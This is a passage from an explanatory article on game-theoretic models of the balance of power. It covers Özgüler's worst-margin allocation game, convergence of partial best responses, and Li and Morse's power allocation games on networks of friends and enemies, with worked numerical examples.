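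Sezer and Özgüler work out another case, with resources of 50, 30 and 10. The hegemon directs 35 units at the state with 30 and 15 at the state with 10, which puts it 5 ahead of each.

A hegemon's lead over each rival can be very small, because the hegemon has to divide its resources among all of them. If a state with 11 units faces ten rivals with 1 unit each, it can put 1.1 units against each rival, which is a lead of only 0.1.

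A hegemon with modest aims has more choice in how it divides its resources. If the three states have 11, 6 and 4 units, the hegemon could direct 7 at state 2 and 4 at state 3, which would put it 1 unit ahead of state 2 and level with state 3. The weaker states may also leave themselves worse off by opposing each other. For example, if each state wants to minimize its total insecurity, the hegemon might direct 6 units at state 2 and 5 at state 3, while the two weaker states direct 3 units each at one another. State 2 then has 3 units left for the hegemon, and state 3 has only 1. Neither can reduce its total insecurity on its own, so this too is an equilibrium, even though both would be better off if they stopped opposing each other.

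The existence of an equilibrium follows from a general theorem named after Debreu, Fan and Glicksberg, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* sets as an exercise. In this model, its conditions come to three things:

- Each state's possible allocations form a closed and bounded set, and the average of any two of them is also possible.
- A small change in the allocations never makes a payoff jump.
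- If a state averages two of its own allocations, the result is never worse for it than the worse of the two.

All four payoffs meet these conditions, whatever the resources are. The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is balanced.

Domination by a hegemon does not depend on the worst-margin payoff either. In the game of Zhang and colleagues, a country wants first to stay out of danger and then to leave as few of its enemies safe as possible. A country is safe only if its total support is greater than the total threat against it. Zhang and colleagues proved that if all countries are enemies and one is a hegemon, the hegemon is the only safe country in every Nash equilibrium. If the countries have 11, 6 and 4 units, the hegemon can direct 6 and 4 units at its rivals and keep 1 at home, so neither rival is safe.

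### When states have different aims

In the cases so far, all states are equally modest or equally ambitious, which is unlikely in practice. Özgüler also examined systems in which some states have the worst-margin payoff while others are modest or irrational, with the irrational states allocating arbitrarily. An arbitrary allocation still has to add up to the state's resource, which limits the harm it can do.

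A single modest state among ambitious ones does not pay for its modesty. If there is no hegemon, no other state can be ahead of it in equilibrium. Özgüler goes further and concludes that balance is the only possible equilibrium in such a system. This is true of three states but not of four, as the following allocation shows. State 1 is modest and the others are ambitious:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Resource |
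|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | – | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.15 | – | 0.75 | 0 | 0.9 |
| State 3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | – | 0 | 0.8 |
| State 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.7 |

State 1 is 0.1 ahead of state 4, which already directs all its resources at state 1. States 2 and 3 each have exactly as many resources as their rivals direct at them, so neither can raise its worst margin above zero. An ambitious state 1 would spread its surplus over all three fronts, forcing states 2 and 3 to respond, but a modest state 1 has no reason to do this, and the imbalance remains. Özgüler's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that a disadvantaged ambitious state is behind every advantaged rival, whereas state 4 is behind only state 1. The other states therefore tolerate the modest state, which may still dominate one of them.

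A strong state that allocates arbitrarily can do much more damage. Suppose the resources are 5, 4, 2 and 2, and that state 2 allocates arbitrarily while the others are ambitious. State 2 happens to direct nothing at state 1, its strongest rival, and 2 units at each of the weak states:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
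| State 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| State 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 2 |
| State 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 2 |

The three ambitious states are each making a best response. State 1 is 1 unit ahead of everyone, although it holds well under half of the 13 units. States 3 and 4 are each 1 unit behind both stronger states. State 2 has hurt itself by leaving state 1 unopposed, but it has hurt the weak states more, because they must use half their resources to counter it.

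An ambitious state can get ahead of everyone in this way only if it and the arbitrary state together hold more than half of all resources. The other ambitious states never direct more at the arbitrary state than it directs at them, and they direct everything else at the leader. If the arbitrary state is small, it cannot divert enough of their resources from the leader. This supports Özgüler's view that the danger comes mainly from strong irrational states.

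By the same reasoning, if two strong, ambitious states are both advantaged, neither can be behind the other, so the margin between them is zero. Since each has the same margin against all its rivals, both are level with every other state. This holds however the remaining states behave, although those states may still be unequal among themselves. Özgüler therefore considers balance, or something close to it, the most plausible outcome when two or more strong states are ambitious. A superpower surrounded by modest or irrational states would probably dominate them, but another strong, cautious state could be enough to prevent this.

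"Most plausible" is a judgement. Özgüler assumes that a strong state will usually have more resources than the other states direct at it if they allocate at random. He does not calculate how often this happens, and strong states that regard each other as the main threat may not allocate at random.

Özgüler applies the argument to the Cold War, treating the United States and the Soviet Union as the ambitious states and the smaller countries as modest or irrational. He infers that the two powers were in balance, with fluctuations such as the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis. But he assigns these motives without independent evidence and does not measure the resources that states directed at each other, so the example only illustrates the model.

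### Does self-interest produce a "harmony of security"?

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no state could do better without another doing worse. Özgüler proved that, when there is no hegemon, every balanced allocation is efficient under all four payoffs.

When states are modest, only balanced allocations are efficient. Balance gives every state its maximum payoff of zero, while any unbalanced allocation leaves at least one state behind, with a payoff below zero.

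Efficiency is a much weaker condition under the worst-margin payoff, because many very unequal allocations are efficient too. With resources of 8, 6 and 4, for example, states 2 and 3 might direct everything at each other while state 1 directs 4 units at each of them. State 1 is then 4 units ahead of each. No other allocation gives it such a large worst margin, so any change would make it worse off. The allocation is therefore efficient, even though states 2 and 3 have no defence against state 1.

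Özgüler's second standard, the highest possible sum of all the states' payoffs, does exclude such cases. Balanced allocations, and only those, meet it. In the example just given, the worst margins are 4, −4 and −4, which add up to −4, while in a balanced allocation they add up to zero. In general, if one state is ahead of every other by at least some amount, each of the others is behind it by at least that amount, so with three or more states the losses outweigh the gain. But Özgüler also describes the payoffs as ordinal, meaning that they only rank outcomes from better to worse. Adding them across states has no clear meaning, because the model doesn't specify whether a gain of 4 matters as much to one state as a loss of 4 matters to another.

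From these results, Özgüler derives a "principle of the harmony of security", which says that if there is no hegemon and every state attends to its weakest front, the only possible equilibrium is one where no state is ahead of another. This requires no treaty, world government or concern for other states. The name recalls the doctrine of the harmony of interests, which holds that people serve the community by pursuing their own interests and which the historian E. H. Carr criticized. Özgüler considers the closest parallel to be the first welfare theorem of economics, which states that competitive markets lead to an efficient outcome under certain conditions.

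The harmony requires ambitious states, meaning ones that always want a larger margin. Modest states may stop at an equilibrium in which some dominate others, because those ahead see no reason to change. Among ambitious states, such an equilibrium cannot last. Özgüler suggests that ambition could also make the world safer, since long domination would keep the dominated states worried and might lead to crises. That is a reasonable guess, but the model does not include crises and so cannot confirm it.

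Calling the result "security" is more doubtful. Özgüler acknowledges that states in balance are equally insecure as much as they are equally secure. Li and Morse call every state with enemies in such an equilibrium *precarious*, because its support only just equals the threat against it. Such a state has no reserve against mistakes or surprises, even if it wants one.

The states cannot all do better than this, because the margins across the system always add up to zero, so one state can have a reserve only if another has a deficit. Allowing states to keep resources at home does not change this. In the game of Zhang and colleagues, if states with 8, 6 and 4 units kept all their resources at home, all three would be safe. But state 1 could then direct 6 units at state 2 and make it precarious. State 1 would prefer that outcome, so keeping everything at home is not an equilibrium. Zhang and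 colleagues proved that when all countries are enemies, no Nash equilibrium leaves them all safe. If none is a hegemon, there is always an equilibrium in which none is safe.

The comparison with markets is also misleading in one respect, because trade can leave both sides with something they value more than what they gave up, whereas matching a rival's forces only cancels them out. With resources of 8, 6 and 4, the three states use 18 units to reach margins of zero. With resources of 4, 3 and 2, they would reach the same margins using only 9 units, by directing 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 units at each other on the three fronts. All four payoffs are the same in both cases because none of them includes the cost of the resources. Balance is therefore efficient only as a way of dividing forces that the states already have, and all of them might gain by agreeing to have fewer.

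## Why a balance that exists can be hard to reach and keep

Once states are in a balanced allocation, none of them can gain by leaving it, but this does not explain how they would get there. Each government has to choose its allocation without knowing what the others will choose, and then revise it as theirs change.

### Aiming at different balances

Three states have at most one balanced allocation. A government that knows all three states' resources can therefore calculate its own part of that allocation and expect the others to do the same. With four or more states and no near-hegemon, there are infinitely many balanced allocations, and governments in the model have no reason to prefer one to another.

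Özgüler describes four states that all want balance and still miss it. Suppose they have resources of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. States 1 and 2 have one balanced table in mind, state 3 has another and state 4 a third:

| Front | Plan of states 1 and 2 | Plan of state 3 | Plan of state 4 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 against 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 against 0.8 |
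| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 against 0.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 against 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 against 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 against 0 |

State 1 ends up 0.7 short against both state 3 and state 4. The other three states direct all their resources at state 1 and none at each other, as they would if they had allied against it. State 1 cannot tell from the allocations that this was an accident. Knowing every state's resources would not help, because the states disagree only about which balance to aim for.

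Özgüler thinks this uncertainty gives even a state without ambitions a reason to want a positive margin. But one state's positive margin is another's negative one. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the more general problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Between the world wars, Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted their country to be insecure, but a British navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping was bound to threaten any state with a coast, trade or colonies. In the four-state example, states 3 and 4 were not even trying to get ahead of state 1.

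The states would miss by much less if they agreed on who is most threatening. Özgüler calls a balanced allocation consistent if, for any two states, the other two agree on which of them deserves more resources. Let x be what states 2 and 4 direct at each other, and y what states 3 and 4 do. In the example, a balanced allocation is then consistent when:

0.6 < 2x + y < 0.7

0 < x − y < 0.1

These conditions leave only about 1.4 per cent of the possible combinations of x and y. In one of them, state 1 directs about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.28 units at states 2, 3 and 4. The amount on any front varies by at most 0.1 across the consistent allocations, so if states aimed at different allocations, their amounts on any front would differ by at most 0.1.

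According to Özgüler, four states have exactly one consistent balance if the three strongest or the three weakest have equal resources. Four states with 6 units each would direct 2 units at each of the other three. But governments may not agree about threats. They may all see the state with the most resources as the most dangerous, but if they worry more about nearby states, each will have a different list of threats.

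### When everyone corrects at once

States could respond to what their rivals do instead of choosing a balanced allocation in advance. This can fail even when only one balance exists.

Suppose three states have 2 units each and the worst-margin payoff. Each directs 1.2 units at the next state and 0.8 at the previous one, with state 1 coming after state 3. State 1 therefore faces 0.8 units from state 2 and 1.2 from state 3, and its best response is to match both. If all three states respond this way at once, each directs 0.8 units at the next state and 1.2 at the previous one, which reverses every lead. Their next responses restore the original allocation, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. If each state instead moves only halfway towards its best response, all three direct 1 unit at each rival and reach balance in one step.

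The reason is that each state corrects for its rivals' errors without allowing for the corrections they are making at the same time. Under the worst-margin payoff, a state with two rivals tries to make its two margins equal. For state 1, this means:

a(1,2) = (r1 + a(2,1) − a(3,1))/2

The formula holds as long as the result is neither negative nor more than r1. Let e1 be the amount by which state 1 directs too much at state 2, compared with the balanced allocation. Similarly, let e2 be state 2's excess against state 3, and e3 state 3's excess against state 1. Because each state uses its whole resource, it directs too little at its other rival by the same amount. After everyone responds, the errors are:

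new e1 = −(e2 + e3)/2

new e2 = −(e1 + e3)/2

new e3 = −(e1 + e2)/2

Adding the three equations shows that the sum of the errors changes sign but not size. Subtracting one equation from another shows that the difference between any two errors halves. The response map therefore has eigenvalues of −1, ½ and ½, where an eigenvalue is the factor by which the map multiplies a particular pattern of errors. The factor −1 applies when all the errors are equal, as in the example, where each is 0.2.

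If every state moves only a fraction f of the way to its best response, the factors become 1 − 2f and 1 − f/2. Both are smaller than 1 in size for any f between 0 and 1, so the errors die out as long as states stop short of a full correction. Moving halfway removes the shared error immediately but leaves three quarters of the differences. Moving 80 per cent of the way gives the fastest guaranteed progress, shrinking both kinds of error by 40 per cent each time.

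Sezer and Özgüler found the same pattern in simulations with resources of 40, 30 and 20. They started state 1 with all 40 units directed at state 3, while the other two already had their balanced allocations. When the states made their full response each time, the allocations kept oscillating. If we follow the rule further, state 1 ends up alternating between about 10 and 20 units directed at state 3, while state 3 alternates between about 20 and 10 directed back. When the states moved only halfway to their full response each time, they reached the balanced allocation.

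### Does partial adjustment always work?

Sezer and Özgüler strongly believed that partial steps always converge, but had not proved it. They did state a theorem for a version in which states adjust continuously, moving resources from fronts where they are doing well to those where they are doing badly. A state needs to know only its own allocations and the resources others direct at it.

The step-by-step rule also converges, by a theorem that Krasnoselskij and Schaefer proved in the 1950s and Berinde (2019) restates in *Approximating fixed points of enriched nonexpansive mappings by Krasnoselskij iteration*. It covers rules that never move two points further apart. Applying such a rule in full each time may not converge. For example, the rule that turns x into 1 − x swaps 0 and 1 for ever. But moving only a fixed fraction of the way to the rule's output each time leads to a point that the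 rule leaves unchanged, under conditions that a system of allocations meets.

The states' joint best response under the worst-margin payoff is a rule of this kind. Each state first matches the amount each rival directs at it, which swaps the rows and columns of the table. If these amounts do not add up to its resource, it raises or lowers them all equally, stopping at zero wherever an amount would become negative. *Projection onto the probability simplex* (2013) gives a formula of the same form for the permitted point nearest to a given one. Swapping rows and columns does not change the distance between two tables, and replacing each with the nearest permitted table cannot increase it. Partial steps therefore lead to a Nash equilibrium for any number of states, provided that all the states move the same fraction of the way. Without a hegemon, this equilibrium is a balanced allocation.

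Taking turns also prevents the endless swapping. The same problem occurs in Cournot's model of competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce given what the others produce. *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) recounts that two firms responding simultaneously settle down, whereas three can oscillate forever. Firms that respond one at a time reach equilibrium. As long as no firm hits a limit on its output, the three firms' errors follow the same equations as the three states' errors.

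When one state responds alone, it lowers the sum of the squared margins, unless it is already making its best response. In the example with 2 units each, the largest margin falls from 0.4 to 0.075 after each state has had two turns. Real governments probably fall somewhere between taking turns and all responding at once. They do not all decide on the same day, but a government that takes years to move its forces may be responding to a threat that its rival has already reduced.

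States that adjust their allocations also don't need to agree on a balance beforehand, because the starting point helps determine which one they reach. Sezer and Özgüler ran their continuous rule for four states with resources of 50, 40, 30 and 10. States 1 and 4 ended up directing 8.66 units at each other from one starting allocation and 10 from another.

Özgüler concluded that a balance is intrinsically difficult to reach unless something first reduces the number of possible balances. The convergence theorem suggests this is too pessimistic for cautious states that can observe their rivals' allocations and have time to adjust. The theorem assumes that nobody attacks while the margins are still unequal and that resources stay fixed, although *Nash-equilibrium Seeking Algorithm for Power-Allocation Games on Networks of International Relations* (2025) proves convergence in a related model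 where power changes.

### No room for error

Even after states reach a balance, a small mistake by one of them can make two insecure. With resources of 8, 6 and 4, state 1 should direct 5 units at state 2 and 3 at state 3. If it directs 4.9 and 3.1 instead, state 1 falls 0.1 behind state 2, and state 3 falls 0.1 behind state 1. If all three then keep responding fully and simultaneously, the error never disappears. It spreads until each pair of states is about 0.07 units out of balance, and the lead in each pair reverses with every round of responses. The error would fade if the states responded only partially.

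Exact balance is almost impossible in practice, and Özgüler calls a world in that condition fictitious. He still describes the Cold War balance as stable because disturbances such as the Yom Kippur War faded, but that is a historical judgement that goes beyond his static model. The practical questions are how far margins stray from zero and how much deviation a state can safely tolerate.

According to Jervis, a state that can survive a surprise attack has time to see what others are doing, so it does not need to match their arms in peacetime. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain's isolation and political stability let it tolerate minor wars on the Continent. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not safely wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear.

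A state that feels safe only because it is stronger than the rest will alarm them. Jervis therefore puts more hope in conditions that make defence easier than attack. If a state needs only 0.8 units to hold off 1, for example, three states that each direct 1 unit at each rival all have 0.2 units to spare on every front. This is impossible in Özgüler's model, because a unit directed at a rival offsets exactly one unit coming back. A balance is therefore fragile partly because of that assumption, and this fragility matters most where attackers have the advantage.

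### One, two or several strong states

Özgüler used these ideas to compare systems with different numbers of strong states. He proved that a hegemon with the worst-margin payoff is ahead of every other state in any Nash equilibrium, however the others behave. Many allocations among the weaker states may still be possible, but those states all know which state to fear. He considers a similar result plausible for a superpower but did not prove it.

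Özgüler argued that two strong states face less uncertainty because the set of balanced allocations is small. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, also considers systems with more than two great powers harder to manage, but because uncertainty about the states' relative capabilities grows with their number and the strength of coalitions is hard to estimate. In Özgüler's model, by contrast, states can fail to coordinate their allocations even when they know every state's resources exactly.

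The four-state formulas show how much room there is in different systems. Each of these has 22 units in total:

| Resources | What the first two states can direct at each other in a balance |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 1, 1 | 9 to 10 |
| 7, 7, 7, 1 | 3 to 4 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 0 to 5.5 |

The range of balances is much wider with four strong states than with two, as Özgüler's argument implies, but it is no wider with three. This follows from his own proof, in which the set of balances is small if every state from the fourth onwards is weak enough, or if the strongest is close to being a near-hegemon. The argument from multiplicity is therefore a reason to prefer two strong states to four, but not to three.

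The weak states must also have few resources in total. Suppose two states have 10 units each and twenty others have 1 each. The two strong states might each direct all 10 units at the other, or none, in which case each is matched against ten of the weak states. So with two great powers and many small ones, it can be very uncertain how much the great powers direct at each other.

Özgüler also considered two strong states that allocate arbitrarily among small, ambitious ones. He judged that their irrationality would probably not hurt them, because they would usually have enough resources to stay ahead. The small states would be left insecure. He also expected balance among several strong, ambitious states, but this too is a judgement, since arbitrary allocations by other states can still put one of the strong states ahead of everyone.

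In 2013, Özgüler imagined that China, Russia, India, the European powers and Japan would keep catching up with the United States, and that countries such as Brazil and Turkey would join the competition. He expected the many possible balances to cause large oscillations and frequent misunderstandings, which diplomats would have to manage. The misunderstandings are a reasonable inference from the four-state example, but the oscillations are a conjecture. States with 40, 30 and 20 units can swing by 10 units on every front even though they have only one balance. Four equal states have infinitely many balances and still settle down if they adjust in equal partial steps. The size of the swings depends at least as much on how governments respond to each other as on how many balances they could reach.

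## 2016 to 2026: adding friends and enemies

In Özgüler's model, states can only oppose each other, but real governments also arm their friends and ignore much of the world. In 2016, the political scientist Yuke Li and the engineer A. Stephen Morse, both then at Yale, proposed a game that includes these options. If all states are enemies, the 1998 condition for a balanced allocation still applies, but balance is only one of several possible outcomes. If some states are friends, the condition becomes stricter.

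### The power allocation game

*Game of Power Allocation on Networks* (Li and Morse, 2016) starts from a signed network, in which each link between two states is either friendly or hostile. States without a link have no dealings with each other. A state can keep part of its resource at home, give part to its friends and direct the rest at its enemies.

A state's total support is what it keeps at home, plus what it directs at its enemies, plus what its friends send it. The total threat is everything its enemies direct at it. The state is *safe* if its support is greater than the threat, *precarious* if the two are equal, and *in danger* if its support is smaller. Li and colleagues count a safe or precarious state as surviving. No state loses resources in this version of the game, so being in danger only describes how the forces are arranged.

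A unit directed at an enemy adds as much to a state's support as a unit kept at home. The difference between support and threat is therefore:

own resource − aid given to friends + aid received from friends − everything enemies direct at it

If all states are enemies, there is no aid, and a state's safety depends only on how much the others direct at it. A state with 8 units is safe if its enemies direct a total of 7 at it and in danger if they direct 9. How it divides its own 8 doesn't matter, because a surplus on one front makes up for a deficit on another. In Özgüler's model, by contrast, a state can improve its weakest front by moving resources there.

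A state can still change the safety of others. Each state wants above all to survive, but it also wants its friends to survive and its enemies not to be safe. A precarious enemy meets that last aim as well as one in danger, so a state has no reason to direct more resources at an enemy than it takes to remove that enemy's surplus.

### Four outcomes for the same three states

Li and Morse give four equilibria for three mutual enemies with resources of 8, 6 and 4:

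| Sole survivor | State 1 (8 units) | State 2 (6 units) | State 3 (4 units) | Threat to 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 4 at state 2, 2 at state 3, 2 at home | 2 at state 1, 4 at state 3 | 4 at state 2 | 2, 8, 6 |
| State 2 | 4 at state 2, 4 at state 3 | 5 at state 1, 1 at state 3 | 4 at state 1 | 9, 4, 5 |
| State 3 | 6 at state 2, 2 at state 3 | 6 at state 1 | 3 at state 1, 1 at state 2 | 9, 7, 2 |
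| None (all precarious) | 5 at state 2, 3 at state 3 | 5 at state 1, 1 at state 3 | 3 at state 1, 1 at state 2 | 8, 6, 4 |

In the third row, only the weakest state survives, because the other two direct most of their strength at each other. State 1 could make state 3 precarious by directing 4 units at it instead of 2, but it also needs 5 units to stop state 2 from becoming safe, and it has only 8 in total. State 2 would need 5 units against state 1 and 2 against state 3, but it has only 6. Each can keep either enemy from being safe, but not both, so neither gains by redirecting units unless it cares more about state 3 than about its stronger enemy.

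In the first row, states 2 and 3 together have 10 units, enough to make state 1 precarious, but neither can do it alone. The second row works the same way.

The balanced allocation in the last row is at least as good for every state as any of the other three. A sole survivor loses nothing by moving to it, since it still survives and neither enemy is safe, while the other two states escape danger. But no state can bring about this balance by changing only its own allocation, so the states may fail to reach it.

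This cannot happen among Özgüler's ambitious states, which always want a larger lead. In Li and Morse's game, a sole survivor has everything it wants.

Li and colleagues proved that if all states are enemies and each has less than the others combined, some equilibrium has exactly one survivor. The survivor can be much smaller than the other states. Suppose three states have 10, 10 and 1 units. The two large states direct all their units at each other, and the small one directs half a unit at each of them. Both large states face 10.5 units and are in danger, while the small one faces none. If one large state redirected 1 unit at the small state to make it precarious, its large enemy would face only 9.5 units and become safe.

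Li and Morse also showed that the game always has an equilibrium, and gave a simple way to find one. Go through the hostile pairs in any order, and let both states in each pair commit as much as the one with less still has available. Whatever remains at the end stays at home. Li and Morse (2022), in *Games on signed graphs*, treat the order of the pairs as the order in which confrontations begin. With resources of 8, 6 and 4, it determines who ends up safe:

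| First confrontation | What the three states have left after it | Only safe state at the end | What it keeps at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 1 and 2 | 2, 0, 4 | State 3 | 2 |
| States 1 and 3 | 4, 6, 0 | State 2 | 2 |
| States 2 and 3 | 8, 2, 0 | State 1 | 6 |

The safe state is always the one that stayed out of the first confrontation. If it has r units and the other two have p and q, it keeps r − |p − q|, which is positive as long as each of the other two has less than half of the total. Li and Morse connect such outcomes to a strategy that the political scientist John Mearsheimer calls "bait and bleed", in which a state draws its rivals into conflict with each other.

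The same resources can lead to several outcomes, so a prediction has to include how likely each one is. Li, Morse, and two co-authors therefore proposed simulating how the states adjust from many different initial allocations and recording which equilibria they reach.

### When friends can help

Friends may be unable to help even when they want to. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a state with 6 units has an enemy with 9. Its friend has the 3 units that would make up the difference, but needs them to defend against its own enemy, which also has 3. Each state puts its own survival first, so the friend sends nothing. Adding up the resources of a state's friends can therefore overstate its protection.

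Li and colleagues also state that a group of mutual friends survives in every equilibrium if it has at least as many resources as all its enemies combined, but this is not true in general. Suppose three friends, A, B and C, have 2, 4 and 4 units. An outsider with 8 units is hostile only to A and directs all of them at A. A is 6 units short, and neither B nor C can make up the difference alone, so neither gains by sending aid. This is therefore an equilibrium in which A is in danger, although the friends have 10 units against 8.

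The proof does not account for this because it allows several friends to change their allocations together, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each state considers only its own changes. If B and C could commit to sending 3 units each, A would survive. A binding agreement here could save a state that its friends would otherwise fail to rescue, whereas in Wagner's game a binding agreement between two attackers could destroy the third state.

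Li and Morse give two conditions, missing from the 1998 theorem, for when an alliance is close enough to count as one state. All its members must be friends with each other, and they must all have the same relations with every outsider. A, B and C meet the first condition but not the second, because B and C are not enemies of the state that threatens A.

### Balance when some states are not enemies

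In a balanced allocation, each state with enemies now directs all its resources at them, and any two enemies direct equal amounts at each other. States direct nothing at their friends, and a state without enemies keeps all its resources at home.

We can find out when this is possible by looking at groups whose members are not hostile to each other. Everything such a group has must go to enemies outside the group, and those enemies must match every unit. They cannot match more than they have. This gives a necessary condition:

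**No group of states without hostility among its members may have more resources than all its enemies combined.**

The condition applies to every group of states that have enemies, including groups with only one member. States with 8, 6 and 4 units therefore cannot balance if the two weaker ones are friends, because together they have more units than their only enemy. If all three are enemies, the only groups without internal hostility are single states, so the condition reduces to the 1998 theorem's requirement that no state be a hegemon.

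Two enemies becoming friends can therefore destroy a balance. While the states with 6 and 4 units were enemies, each directed 1 unit at the other. Once they are friends, they must direct those 2 units at state 1, which has no units left to match them.

#### Why the condition is also sufficient

Behrend (2013), in *Fractional Perfect b-Matching Polytopes I*, proved that the condition is sufficient for any network. The theorem is pure mathematics and concerns numbers assigned to the links of a network, where the numbers on the links meeting at each point must add up to a given total. The proof starts with networks in which every hostile link runs between two sides.

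Li and Morse turn the two-sided case into a problem about flow through pipes. A source sends water to each state on the left, and each state on the right drains into a sink, through a pipe whose capacity is that state's resource. In the middle, pipes of unlimited capacity connect enemies. A balanced allocation is a flow that fills every pipe out of the source and every pipe into the sink. The flow in each middle pipe is the amount two enemies direct at each other.

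By a standard theorem, the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity we must cut to separate the source from the sink. We cannot cut the unlimited pipes, so if we leave the pipes to some group on the left intact, we have to cut the drains of all that group's enemies. This removes less capacity than cutting every pipe on the left only if the group has more resources than its enemies combined. If no group does, and both sides have the same total, water can fill every pipe of limited capacity.

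The same condition follows from a theorem that Philip Hall published in 1935. Suppose each person in one group needs a different partner from another group. Hall showed that this is possible exactly when every set of people in the first group has at least as many acceptable partners in total as it has members. We can treat every unit of resources as a person and every unit belonging to an enemy as an acceptable partner. If the two sides have equal totals, pairing everyone off produces a balanced allocation in whole units.

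Behrend extends the result to any network by doubling it. Each state appears once on the left and once on the right, with its full resource both times, and pipes connect each state on the left to its enemies on the right. A flow that fills every pipe gives an allocation in which each state directs its whole resource at its enemies and faces the same total in return. The two amounts on a front may still differ, but replacing both with their average makes them equal without changing any state's total.

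For example, the earlier whole-unit division for states with 5, 4 and 4 units has fronts of 3 against 2, 3 against 2 and 2 against 1. Averaging the two sides of each front gives the balanced allocation, with 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 units on each side.

The remaining groups to check are those in the doubled network with members who are enemies of each other. A member with an enemy inside the group is also one of the group's enemies, so its resource counts on both sides and cancels out. The other members have no enemies inside the group, and the original condition already covers them.

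### Two blocs must be exactly equal

Now suppose that the states form two blocs, with friends inside each bloc and every member hostile to every member of the other. Neither bloc contains any hostility, and each contains all of the other's enemies. Neither may therefore have more than the other, so a balanced allocation exists only if their totals are exactly equal. Blocs of 8 + 4 and 7 + 5 both have 12 units, and one way to balance them is:

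| | Against the state with 7 | Against the state with 5 | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| State with 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Blocs of 8 + 4 and 8 + 5 units cannot balance because their totals, 12 and 13, differ, although no state holds a third of all the units. If the same four states were all enemies, they would have infinitely many balanced allocations.

Many distributions of resources thus meet the condition for balance without alliances, but almost none do once states form them. Burns assumed an odd number of equal Powers to keep them from dividing into two equal alliances. Yet two blocs can balance only if they are equal. If five equal Powers split three against two, the larger bloc always has a surplus.

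Equal totals may not be enough for a balance if some members of opposite blocs are not enemies. If the state with 8 units is hostile only to the state with 7, it has more units than its only enemy, so a balance is impossible even though both blocs have 12.

Li and Morse left open the case of three or more blocs. Behrend's theorem resolves it if states in different blocs are always enemies. A group without internal hostility then lies inside a single bloc, and its enemies are all the states outside that bloc. A balanced allocation therefore exists exactly when no bloc has more than half of the total, so three or more blocs behave like single states in the 1998 theorem.

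A small third state can make balance possible between two unequal blocs. Blocs with 12 and 13 units cannot balance alone, but they can if a third state with 1 unit is hostile to both and directs that unit at the stronger one. If the third state has 5 units, the total is 30 and both blocs have less than half.

### When states choose their friends

In Li and Morse's second game, states choose their relations instead of dividing resources. Both sides have to agree to a friendship, but either can create a hostile relation alone. No state can end a hostile relation by itself, so universal hostility is always a Nash equilibrium. The world that the 1998 theorem describes can therefore persist even if many of its states would prefer a different one.

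Li and Morse also consider a "power bloc", an alliance with at least half of all resources whose members agree on the relations they want. They prove that the bloc gets those relations in some equilibrium, and attribute the absence of great-power conflict in the postwar order to NATO's use of this advantage. The theorem only weakly supports that claim, because it shows only that such an equilibrium exists, and universal hostility is an equilibrium in the same game. They also suggest that the United States is roughly a single state with at least as much power as all others combined, but it accounted for only a third of the world's military spending in 2025.

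### Sacrificing a friend

Li and Morse's original assumptions about preferences do not settle every choice. For example, they do not determine whether a state would rather save a friend or keep two enemies from being safe when it cannot do both. Zhang, Li and Mei replaced these preferences with a score. A state still puts its own survival first, but it then gets one point for each friend that is not in danger and one for each enemy that is not safe. It may therefore abandon a friend to keep two enemies from being safe.

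The count can also change which enemies a state opposes. Suppose a state with 4 units has three enemies with 4, 2 and 2 units that are not hostile to each other. If it directs all 4 units at the strongest enemy, it has none left for the other two. In Li and Morse's version this can be an equilibrium, since holding down either small enemy would free the large one. Under the new count, the state does better by directing 2 units at each small enemy, which scores two points instead of one.

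This makes the model more flexible, but one point per state is a crude measure. It gives a government as much reason to hold down a minor enemy as to hold down a great power, and as much reason to save a minor friend as to save its most important ally.

Zhang and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists under these preferences too, provided that resources come in whole units. Their procedure starts with every state keeping all its resources at home, then revises the allocation for one state at a time. That state directs its resources at the enemies it can hold down with the fewest resources, and the procedure adjusts those enemies' allocations to match. It makes a revision only if this increases the number of states with nothing left at home, so it stops after at most as many revisions as there are states. At that point, no state can do better by acting alone.

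In the resulting equilibrium, no state is in danger and none sends aid to a friend. Zhang and colleagues compare it to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members stayed out of the Cold War blocs, though they claim only a similarity in incentives. Other equilibria can be much worse. In their six-country example, one equilibrium leaves no country in danger, while another leaves two.

### Why mutual enemies are never all safe

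By the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, mutual enemies are never all safe in equilibrium, with or without a hegemon. To see why, suppose that every state were safe, and let s(i) be the amount by which state i's support exceeds the threat against it. No state j could make state i precarious even by moving everything it has to that front, since otherwise it would do so and gain a point. Therefore:

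r(j) − a(j,i) < s(i)

Here r(j) is state j's resource. Arrange the states in a circle, apply this inequality to each state and the next one, and add the results. What enemies direct at each other cancels out when we add up s(i) for all the states, leaving only what they keep at home. This gives:

total resources − what each state directs at the next < total kept at home

But the resources that states keep at home and those they direct at the next state cannot add up to more than their total resources, so the assumption that every state was safe must be false.

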